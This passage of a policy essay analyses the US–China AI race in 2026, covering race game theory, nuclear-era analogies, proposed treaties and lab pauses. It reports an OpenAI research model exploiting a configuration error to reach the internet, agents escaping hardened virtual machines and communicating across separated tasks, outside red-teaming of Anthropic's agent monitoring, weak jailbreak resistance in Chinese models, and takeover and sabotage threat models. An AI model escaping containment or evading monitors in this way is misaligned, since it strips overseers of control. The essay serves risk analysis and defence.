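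Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It is paying the consultancy Accenture to provide embedded evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. But Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). There are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

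Evaluators without authority can find problems, but they can't stop a company that carries on despite their findings. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version.

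Other American companies have also worked with outside evaluators. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic. OpenAI is expanding its work with outside evaluators, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

### Developers who don't follow

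Most of this spread has been among American companies, which compete for the same staff and answer to the same government. Chinese developers are a harder test of whether safety practices spread. According to Anthropic, the few leading Chinese developers that had published safety evaluations by 2025 had disclosed none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model also did poorly in the American government's jailbreak test, which suggests that the gap is in the models' safeguards as well as in what developers disclose. An independent assessment in April 2026 found a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which refused dangerous requests about CBRN weapons far less often than American models did.

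Anthropic competes with these companies and chose the examples. Still, American developers had spent years publishing ways to train models to refuse harmful requests, so DeepSeek probably could have done better if it had considered this important. The tests also measure only protection against misuse, which doesn't show whether a model is aligned or under its developer's control.

A company that has signed safety commitments may not hold back a capable model, even after a competitor does. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, when it was called Zhipu AI. But in August 2026, four months after Anthropic held back Mythos, Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3, a model of similar ability.

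Whether one such company is enough to prolong the period of acute risk depends on how dangerous that company is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe in any year, and that better methods would cut each developer's chance to 0.1 percent.

| Who adopts the better methods | Chance of surviving 30 years |
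|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% |
| Nine of the ten | 56% |
| All ten | 74% |
| Nine of the ten, if the one that refuses has a 5% yearly risk | 16% |

If one ordinary developer refuses to adopt safer methods, getting the other nine to change still raises the chance of survival from 5 percent to 56 percent, but the acute risk period doesn't end. The last row shows a worse case, and perhaps a more realistic one, since a developer that refuses safer methods is likely to be careless in other ways too.

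The alignment tax also determines how quickly a developer that doesn't use the safer methods gains on those that do. Suppose it is six months behind and would normally move at the same speed as the others. If the safer methods slow the others by 2 percent, it needs 25 years to catch up. If they slow the others by 40 percent, it catches up in 15 months, and from then on the most careless developer has the lead.

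## How rivals respond to a lead

A developer that ignores the leader's safety methods might still hold back if its government agreed to a deal. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both expect a large American lead to help persuade China to accept such a deal. But a lead can also give a rival a reason to speed up or to attack. The rival's choice depends mostly on what it expects to happen if it waits.

### Bargain, race or sabotage

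| Reaction | What the rival does | When it makes sense for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain | Accepts limits in return for benefits, or for limits on the leader | It doubts that it can catch up and trusts the leader to keep a deal |
| Race harder | Spends more, and copies or steals the leader's methods | It thinks it can catch up before the lead becomes decisive |
| Sabotage | Damages the leader's models, data centres or power supply | It expects the lead to become decisive and doesn't trust a deal |

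A rival can do all of these at once. In 1946 the Soviet Union was negotiating over international control of the atomic bomb while building its own with the help of secrets stolen from the American project.

People who see a lead as bargaining power usually stress that the rival will lose hope of catching up. That removes a reason to race, but the rival will still accept a deal only if it expects the leader to honour it. If it doesn't expect that, losing hope makes sabotage more attractive.

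### Why a stronger side's promises are hard to believe

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why states sometimes fight anyway. One reason he gave is the commitment problem. A side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. The other side may therefore act early, while it still has a chance.

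Suppose two countries, the leader in AI and a rival, are dividing something worth 100, and any peaceful settlement gives each a share equal to its chance of winning a war. The rival's chance is 40 percent today, so it gets 40 and the leader gets 60. Each would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it won. By next year, the leader's AI will have cut the rival's chance to 10 percent.

| What happens | Rival gets | Leader gets |
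|---|---|---|
| Both keep today's settlement for good | 40 | 60 |
| The rival fights now | 30 | 50 |
| The rival waits, and the leader demands a new settlement next year | 10 | 90 |

Both countries would rather keep today's settlement than fight. But the rival knows that the leader could demand 90 next year and that it would have to give in. It can expect 30 from fighting now and only 10 from waiting, so it fights. The leader may intend to keep the settlement, but the rival can't verify that, and a later government may not share that intention.

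The rival does better to wait if its losses from fighting now would exceed 30, or if next year's settlement would still leave it with more than 30. Nuclear weapons make both more likely. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI won't let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike. He reasons that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off the internet, while the attacker can't rehearse the actual strike. If he is right, the rival's share next year might fall only to 35, so it would wait.

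In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, right or wrong. A rival that wrongly expects to end up with 10 will still fight. This complicates Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States offer a deal once it is clearly winning. He thinks superintelligence could remove a rival's ability to retaliate, and the more China's leaders believe this, the stronger their reason to act before the offer arrives.

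The commitment problem can also give the leader a motive to strike while it is still stronger, if its advantage is about to end. A promise never to use force is therefore hardest to keep when the rival is about to catch up. The United States was about to lose such a lead in the late 1940s.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. In March 1946, a group of American officials and scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer proposed giving an international authority ownership of the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous nuclear plants. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control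 was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out the controls.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs, then trust them to destroy those bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs and trust a closed dictatorship not to build any in secret. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

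Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that a radical scheme for international control can win broad support when people fear a new technology, but that the support can be shallow and cynical. Some who backed control in public expected it to fail and mainly wanted the other side to take the blame. Secrecy also fed suspicion and kept useful information from people shaping policy. Zaidi and Dafoe think the process looked more like muddling through than grand strategy.

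So the failure of the Baruch Plan is only moderate evidence against bargaining from a lead. A better offer might have had more chance of success, though perhaps not much more. Stalin's main response to the American lead was to race harder. He had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and it is hard to see why he would have accepted any plan that left only the Americans knowing how to make one.

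Some people wanted to use the American monopoly on atomic weapons while it lasted. In January 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had often campaigned for peace, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons.

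The American government never adopted such a plan, for both moral and practical reasons. Preventive war looked like something dictators did, and an official strategy review in 1950 judged that many Americans would find it repugnant. The United States also had only about ten bombs in 1946. In 1949, a military study concluded that even a successful atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not make it surrender, and the Soviet army might have occupied much of western Europe in the meantime.

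The Americans also thought they had more time. In July 1949, the CIA considered the middle of 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

Lasting limits came only after the monopoly had gone.

| Year | Balance between the two countries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Only the United States has the bomb | The Baruch Plan fails |
| 1963 | The United States has several times as many warheads, but each side could devastate the other | A ban on nuclear tests except underground |
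| 1972 | Rough parity in long-range missiles | Limits on missiles and on defences against them |
| 1991 | Rough parity in long-range weapons | Deep cuts, with inspections |

The two sides didn't need equal arsenals to agree to the 1963 treaty. A large lead in numbers didn't prevent agreement once it no longer offered a prospect of victory. Each side seems to have needed to accept that it couldn't escape the other's retaliation, a danger the Cuban missile crisis had made vivid in 1962.

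### How far the comparison goes

Amodei's plan to coordinate with China while keeping its access to chips restricted has the same problem as the Baruch Plan, because the rival has to accept limits first and trust the leader not to exploit its position afterwards. Chinese officials also know how the Cold War ended. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (May 2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow needed more than a decade to start working together on nuclear risks. The counterpart replied that things had ended badly for the Soviet side.

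In other ways the comparison is misleading. An atomic bomb is far more dangerous to its target than to its owner. Kokotajlo makes this point in a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks AI systems built under present conditions would more likely than not turn on the people who made them. If American leaders came to believe that, they would, unlike Truman, have a selfish reason to accept limits.

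China is also much stronger than the Soviet Union was in 1946. It has nuclear weapons and is months behind the United States in AI, while the Soviet Union had no bomb. This strength reduces the danger of a desperate Chinese attack, but it also reduces the leverage the United States could get from its lead.

In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that make military AI recognisable. Such standards might make war less likely, but they would do little about a company that loses control of a civilian system. But training a frontier model takes very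 large data centres, which are hard to hide, and this makes inspection easier.

The 1940s also offer little evidence about sabotage, since the Soviet Union had no practical way to wreck the American bomb factories from a distance. A government with good hackers might be able to wreck an AI training run that way.

### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think governments would use that ability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that built superintelligence could either lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Either outcome would threaten the survival of other states, so major powers would try to disable a rival's project before it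 succeeded.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

1. Spies read developers' messages and break into their phones and offices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly steal models, corrupt training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks delete code or disable data centres and the power plants that supply them.
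4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the buildings.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They argue that a leader couldn't protect itself by burying its data centres. Construction could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could attack before it was finished. They would prefer governments to keep the standoff stable by agreeing on what each step of the escalation ladder means, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which deliberately kept both superpowers vulnerable by limiting missile defences.

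A lead in AI could provoke rivals to use force even if its owner never does. A rival can see a huge data centre and a growing gap in capability, but it can't verify that the owner will keep a promise to stay peaceful. Even if it believed the promise, it would still worry that the owner might lose control of its AI. The leader could reassure rivals by opening its data centres to inspectors or sharing its research, but either step would reduce its lead.

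The main objection is that governments may not know when to sabotage a rival's project. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, so governments have to guess how close it is. Sarah Kreps argues that this period of uncertainty is the most dangerous part of the race, because countries will misjudge each other's progress.

Suppose a government is watching 20 large AI projects abroad, one of which is heading for a decisive advantage. Its spies have a 90 percent chance of recognising that one, and a 10 percent chance of wrongly raising the alarm about each of the others. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. If the government attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit the wrong target, and each attack could start a conflict.

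Secret sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. It works best if the victim believes that a training run failed for ordinary reasons, but then the victim learns nothing about the risk of trying again. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, and they want inspections so that nobody has to rely on spies alone. These additions would make the standoff more like an arms control agreement. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect the standoff to last for decades, so by itself it would only postpone the danger.

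The argument is more convincing about an open bid for dominance, such as a government project to build superintelligence before anyone else, than about a lead of a few months. China could copy American models instead of destroying them. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American AI companies. If so, China is already on the first step of the ladder and has less reason to escalate while the stolen research keeps it close behind. Better security in American companies would protect the lead but might also make sabotage more tempting, which is a problem for people who want stronger security for safety reasons.

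### The argument that racing defeats its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that a government would race to build superintelligence only if it believed that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage. But its rivals can draw the same conclusion, and will then be willing to start a war to stop that government. A technology that powerful would also be very hard to control, especially if it were built in a hurry. If the government did keep control, whoever commanded the system would have enough power to end democracy at home. The assumption that motivates the race therefore implies that it will probably end in war, loss of control or tyranny.

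Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country values the outcome at 10 if both hold back, 6 if only it races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will.

A leader needs more assurance that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Suppose it expects to win, and so values racing at 9 if its rival holds back and at 4 if both race. It should then hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. A lead can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even if it makes the rival keener to agree.

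The argument has a gap, because it assumes that both governments follow the same reasoning to the end. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously currently and believe that time is on their side. Countries can also drift into a race by releasing one slightly better model after another, without anyone deciding to seek dominance. No single release would justify a war, so the fear that ought to restrain both sides might come too late. Still, the argument seriously weakens the strongest case for racing, because anyone who says that the lead will be decisive has to explain why rivals wouldn't try to stop it.

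### What happened in 2026

The year's diplomacy is a small test of the claim that a lead brings a rival to an agreement. The United States was ahead throughout, and Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. Carnegie Endowment (2026), which forecast the outcome well, argued around the time of the first meeting that a grand bargain over AI was neither realistic nor desirable, but that narrow talks about the most extreme risks had become possible because China was investing more in AI safety.

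Amodei published his essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September. By Monday, China's commerce ministry had called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Chinese commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei admits a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation while asking Washington to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models.

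These remarks appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper, so they show China's public position and not necessarily what its leaders think. They also responded to a chief executive's essay, not to an offer from the American government. But Xiang's complaint is an example of Fearon's problem, because China would be helping to slow the race while its rival made sure of staying ahead.

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for an AI incident line before the summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House confirmed the line on the 25th, and the Chinese government did so the next day. Both also announced a regular dialogue on AI, with a meeting due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation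 On AI* (2026) compares the line to the nuclear hotline of the Cold War. The two governments' texts are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi sounded more cautious about the technology than Trump did. This suggests that the lead was making the United States less willing to accept limits, though it doesn't show how the lead was affecting China.

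Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that American companies need to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On the Monday of that week, the US government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

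The Shenzhen agreement extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both are easy to sign because neither country has to slow down or give up an advantage.

There are also signs that China is racing harder. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to build up their own supply. He thinks they are many years behind. Kokotajlo believes export controls have probably made a deal less likely, mainly because they encourage smuggling. If the Chinese government doesn't know where all the smuggled chips are, it can't prove that none of them are in a secret project, even if it wants to.

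Britain, which isn't competing for first place, has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. A country outside the race can propose terms without seeming to protect a lead of its own, but it has little power to make those ahead accept them.

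### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has described a much more ambitious deal in detail. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree around the end of this decade to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and he thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent.

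Plan A rests on four principles:

- Countries buy time by banning rapid, automated AI research.
- Developers publish what happens in their research data centres, so that outsiders can spot dangerous work and everyone can use the safety research. Customers' conversations stay private.
- Other companies and countries catch up with the frontier, so that nobody has a monopoly.
- If the deal collapses, the countries can destroy the data centres built under it, so that the race doesn't restart with far more computing power.

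Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how two governments that don't trust each other could check compliance. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, which only a few factories make. They would trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for the enormous data centres that house most of them. Nearly all chips would then go to licensed sites that both countries can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that these measures would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

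Within those sites, companies would keep improving AI up to a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use the resulting systems to work on alignment. The deal can't last indefinitely, since algorithms improve and treaties break down. The main agreements limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

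The plan's supporters expect China to agree partly because it is behind. If Chinese leaders conclude that they can't catch up in time, they should prefer an enforced tie to losing. On this view, the American lead helps persuade China, much as Aschenbrenner hopes, but only because the United States offers to give it up. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would also give up the lead.

Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going fine. He offers Americans other reasons to sign, which apply whether or not their country is ahead: the AI might escape control, a president or chief executive who commanded it might become a dictator, and frightened rivals might start a world war. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the concessions that would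 attract Beijing would repel Washington, and vice versa.

Shared fear may matter more than the balance of power in getting rivals to agree to stop. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games, in which people play the governments and companies involved. In a fair number of them, the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres together, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped, when it was too late. This suggests that the hard part is becoming frightened early enough, though the games are weak evidence about real governments because players risk nothing by agreeing.

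### What would enforce it

Plan A relies on the threat that if one country breaks the deal, the other can destroy its new data centres, though it would probably lose its own in return. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centres within China's reach, in a country such as Mongolia, while China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's chips without bombing the other's home territory.

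By the definitions used so far, this is coercion, since a country that wanted to leave the deal and race would face a threat meant to stop it. But both countries would have accepted the threat in advance, and each would hold the same power over the other. Neither would be using a lead, and the arrangement works better when neither has one.

The most serious doubt is whether either country would carry out the threat. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, would here deter countries from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could respond only by sacrificing its own data centres, factories and robots, which by then might make up most of its economy.

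China would also fall further behind if it punished an American violation. In the scenario for 2040, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States. Each country also keeps some older chips in storage, safe from destruction, and the American advantage in these is ten to one. Punishing a violation would therefore take China from about half of American computing power to a tenth.

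If nobody carried out the threat, a failed deal could be worse than no deal. Computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought leans towards limiting chips instead and letting software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls that a very reasonable alternative, though he worries that nobody can take back an algorithm once it exists.

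He also defends making the threat so drastic. He wants countries to destroy data centres only to prevent something they fear even more, and to settle smaller disputes with tariffs and ordinary diplomacy. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan includes almost nothing on how the two governments would decide which uses of AI to allow, short of destroying data centres. This gap matters because most disputes would be about research that only one side considers safe. Friedman adds that deliberately leaving data centres vulnerable could invite a pre-emptive attack, or a hasty one during a false alarm.

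Kokotajlo now thinks the plan should start with the United States regulating its own companies. It would then see what China does, and seek a deal if China races ahead. He suggests, for example, making the companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses this would slow American progress by 25 to 50 percent. It would slow China too, because Chinese developers borrow so much from American ones.

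A modest benefit of a lead is that the leader can take the first step without immediately falling behind, which requires no leverage over anyone. If the United States is nine months ahead and slows its progress by a quarter, China needs three years to catch up even if it doesn't slow. Baruch and Gromyko each wanted the other side to go first, and a country that is ahead risks less by doing so.

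## Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

A country or company that is ahead has room to slow down before its rivals do, but its lead protects nobody unless its leaders choose to give up some of it. Researchers have built mathematical models of when a leader would make that choice. There is also a little evidence about what real leaders do, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some of their training in 2026.

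### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

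A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its level of safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

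**s = Δ/e**

up to a maximum of 1. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to be less safe by at least Δ, so its chance of success would be at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The two are equal when s is Δ/e. If the leader took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent, the same as if the lead had doubled instead.

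Leaders in this model use their lead to take precautions. At an enmity of 1, the leader uses all of it, taking just enough precautions to finish level with a second team that takes none. But every team in the model judges the risk correctly, and real leaders may not.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information makes the race more dangerous. The table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 1.5.

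| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capabilities, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether it needs to cut corners. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take more risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise, and a disaster becomes likely if every team turns out to be weak. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead.

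AI companies can constantly see from benchmark rankings who is ahead and by how much, so by this reasoning the rankings may do some harm. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to build the trust they would need to agree to slow down.

A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), found that information about rivals' capabilities can either reduce or intensify competition. States may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could decide the AI race, a close race is especially dangerous.

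### When a lead makes the race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states over time. Each gains technical knowledge at a rate that depends partly on luck, so the one behind can catch up. At each step, a state can use the technology or wait until it understands it better. If it uses the technology, it can choose a weaker version that it understands better or a powerful one that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

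A gap makes this race safer if the two states are only moderately hostile, or if the state behind has little chance of winning even by cutting corners on safety. In either case, the state behind doesn't cut corners unless it catches up. But if the two are very hostile and the gap is small enough that cutting corners could work, the state behind does so, and the leader may respond by taking more risks itself. Catching up would then reduce the danger, because the state behind would no longer need to cut corners to have a chance.

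So a very large American lead could make the race safer, while a modest one makes it more dangerous than a tie. Anthropic's preferred lead of 12 to 24 months might have either effect, because nobody knows how far behind China would have to be before it stopped taking risks to try to win.

Better safety methods can also lead states to take more risk. Suppose a state can use a weak system with a 1 percent chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20 percent chance. It uses the weak system because it considers 20 percent too dangerous. Researchers then halve the risk from the powerful system, and the state decides that 10 percent is acceptable and switches. The actual risk rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. If the researchers had cut the powerful system's risk to 0.5 percent, switching would have made everyone safer.

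*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents this as a problem mainly with rivals that aren't yet using the riskiest technology. Very hostile rivals may already be using it, in which case any safety improvement helps. Sharing safety methods is therefore a worry for the leader mainly when the rival is cautious and the method only partly works.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a deal to avoid a race. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the agreement out of self-interest, so nobody has to enforce it. But when the rewards for being first are high, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

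Fear of catastrophe slows a company down only if the company believes that waiting would make catastrophe less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which no catastrophe, however large, would frighten everyone into waiting. This can happen if two companies would each run a 20 percent risk of catastrophe by deploying their systems, and each is sure that the other will deploy if it waits. The chance of catastrophe is then 20 percent whoever goes first, so each company has only the prize left to consider.

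### The same lead in different hands

Greenblatt's Plans A to E, published in October 2025, show how much could depend on the leader's willingness to slow down. The table gives the time Greenblatt assumes for safety work under each plan.

| Plan | Who makes time for safety | How much |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, by securing a lead | 1 to 3 years |
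| C | The leading company, by spending its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Almost none, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research and came second out of 413 entries in a ranking of AI forecasters for 2025, according to Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. That is a reason to take the estimates seriously, but predicting a year of AI progress is a different task from predicting whether AI will take over.

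A company with a six-month lead could fall under Plan C or Plan D, depending on whether its managers spend those months on safety or leave the problem to a few worried employees. Greenblatt concluded that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have a critical role.

### Promises to pause

A company can say in advance when it would pause development. In 2023, Anthropic committed in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, to pausing if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. In the version it adopted in February 2026, it no longer promises to pause when other developers carry on. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still says it will delay development if it has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is serious.

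This makes caution depend on having a lead, which fits the case for a protective lead. But Anthropic's own managers decide whether its lead is big enough, and they may seldom think it is, since Amodei himself says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic returned to the subject in June, saying that a pause by one company would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Anthropic warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that kept going in secret could take the lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* adds that the developers would also need rules on when a pause starts and ends, and someone to oversee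 it.

A day earlier, OpenAI had published its view that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both positions are reasonable, but they give each company a reason to keep going until somebody else acts.

In his November essay, Amodei makes one promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. For that to happen, the founders would have to conclude that the company's central idea was wrong.

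### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It also announced plans to rewrite its safety rules.

A second pause covered the training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's research models had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

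OpenAI then moved its frontier training offline and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes AI agents escaping from hardened virtual machines, finding new routes to the internet and communicating between tasks that were supposed to be separate. It's much better to find such weaknesses in a deliberate test than during training.

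The two pauses add up to about 25 days, but the first stopped only part of the work. The second was clearly a response to an incident. A company whose model has got onto the internet has strong reasons to stop and fix the problem even if it cares little about other people's safety, because another escape could bring lawsuits or government intervention. The August pause may have been more preventive. Neither pause is much evidence of whether OpenAI would give up time when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

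### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay is a better test. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would wait longer if necessary.

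Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off teams that make its models more capable and onto work such as alignment. The models it already sells were unaffected.

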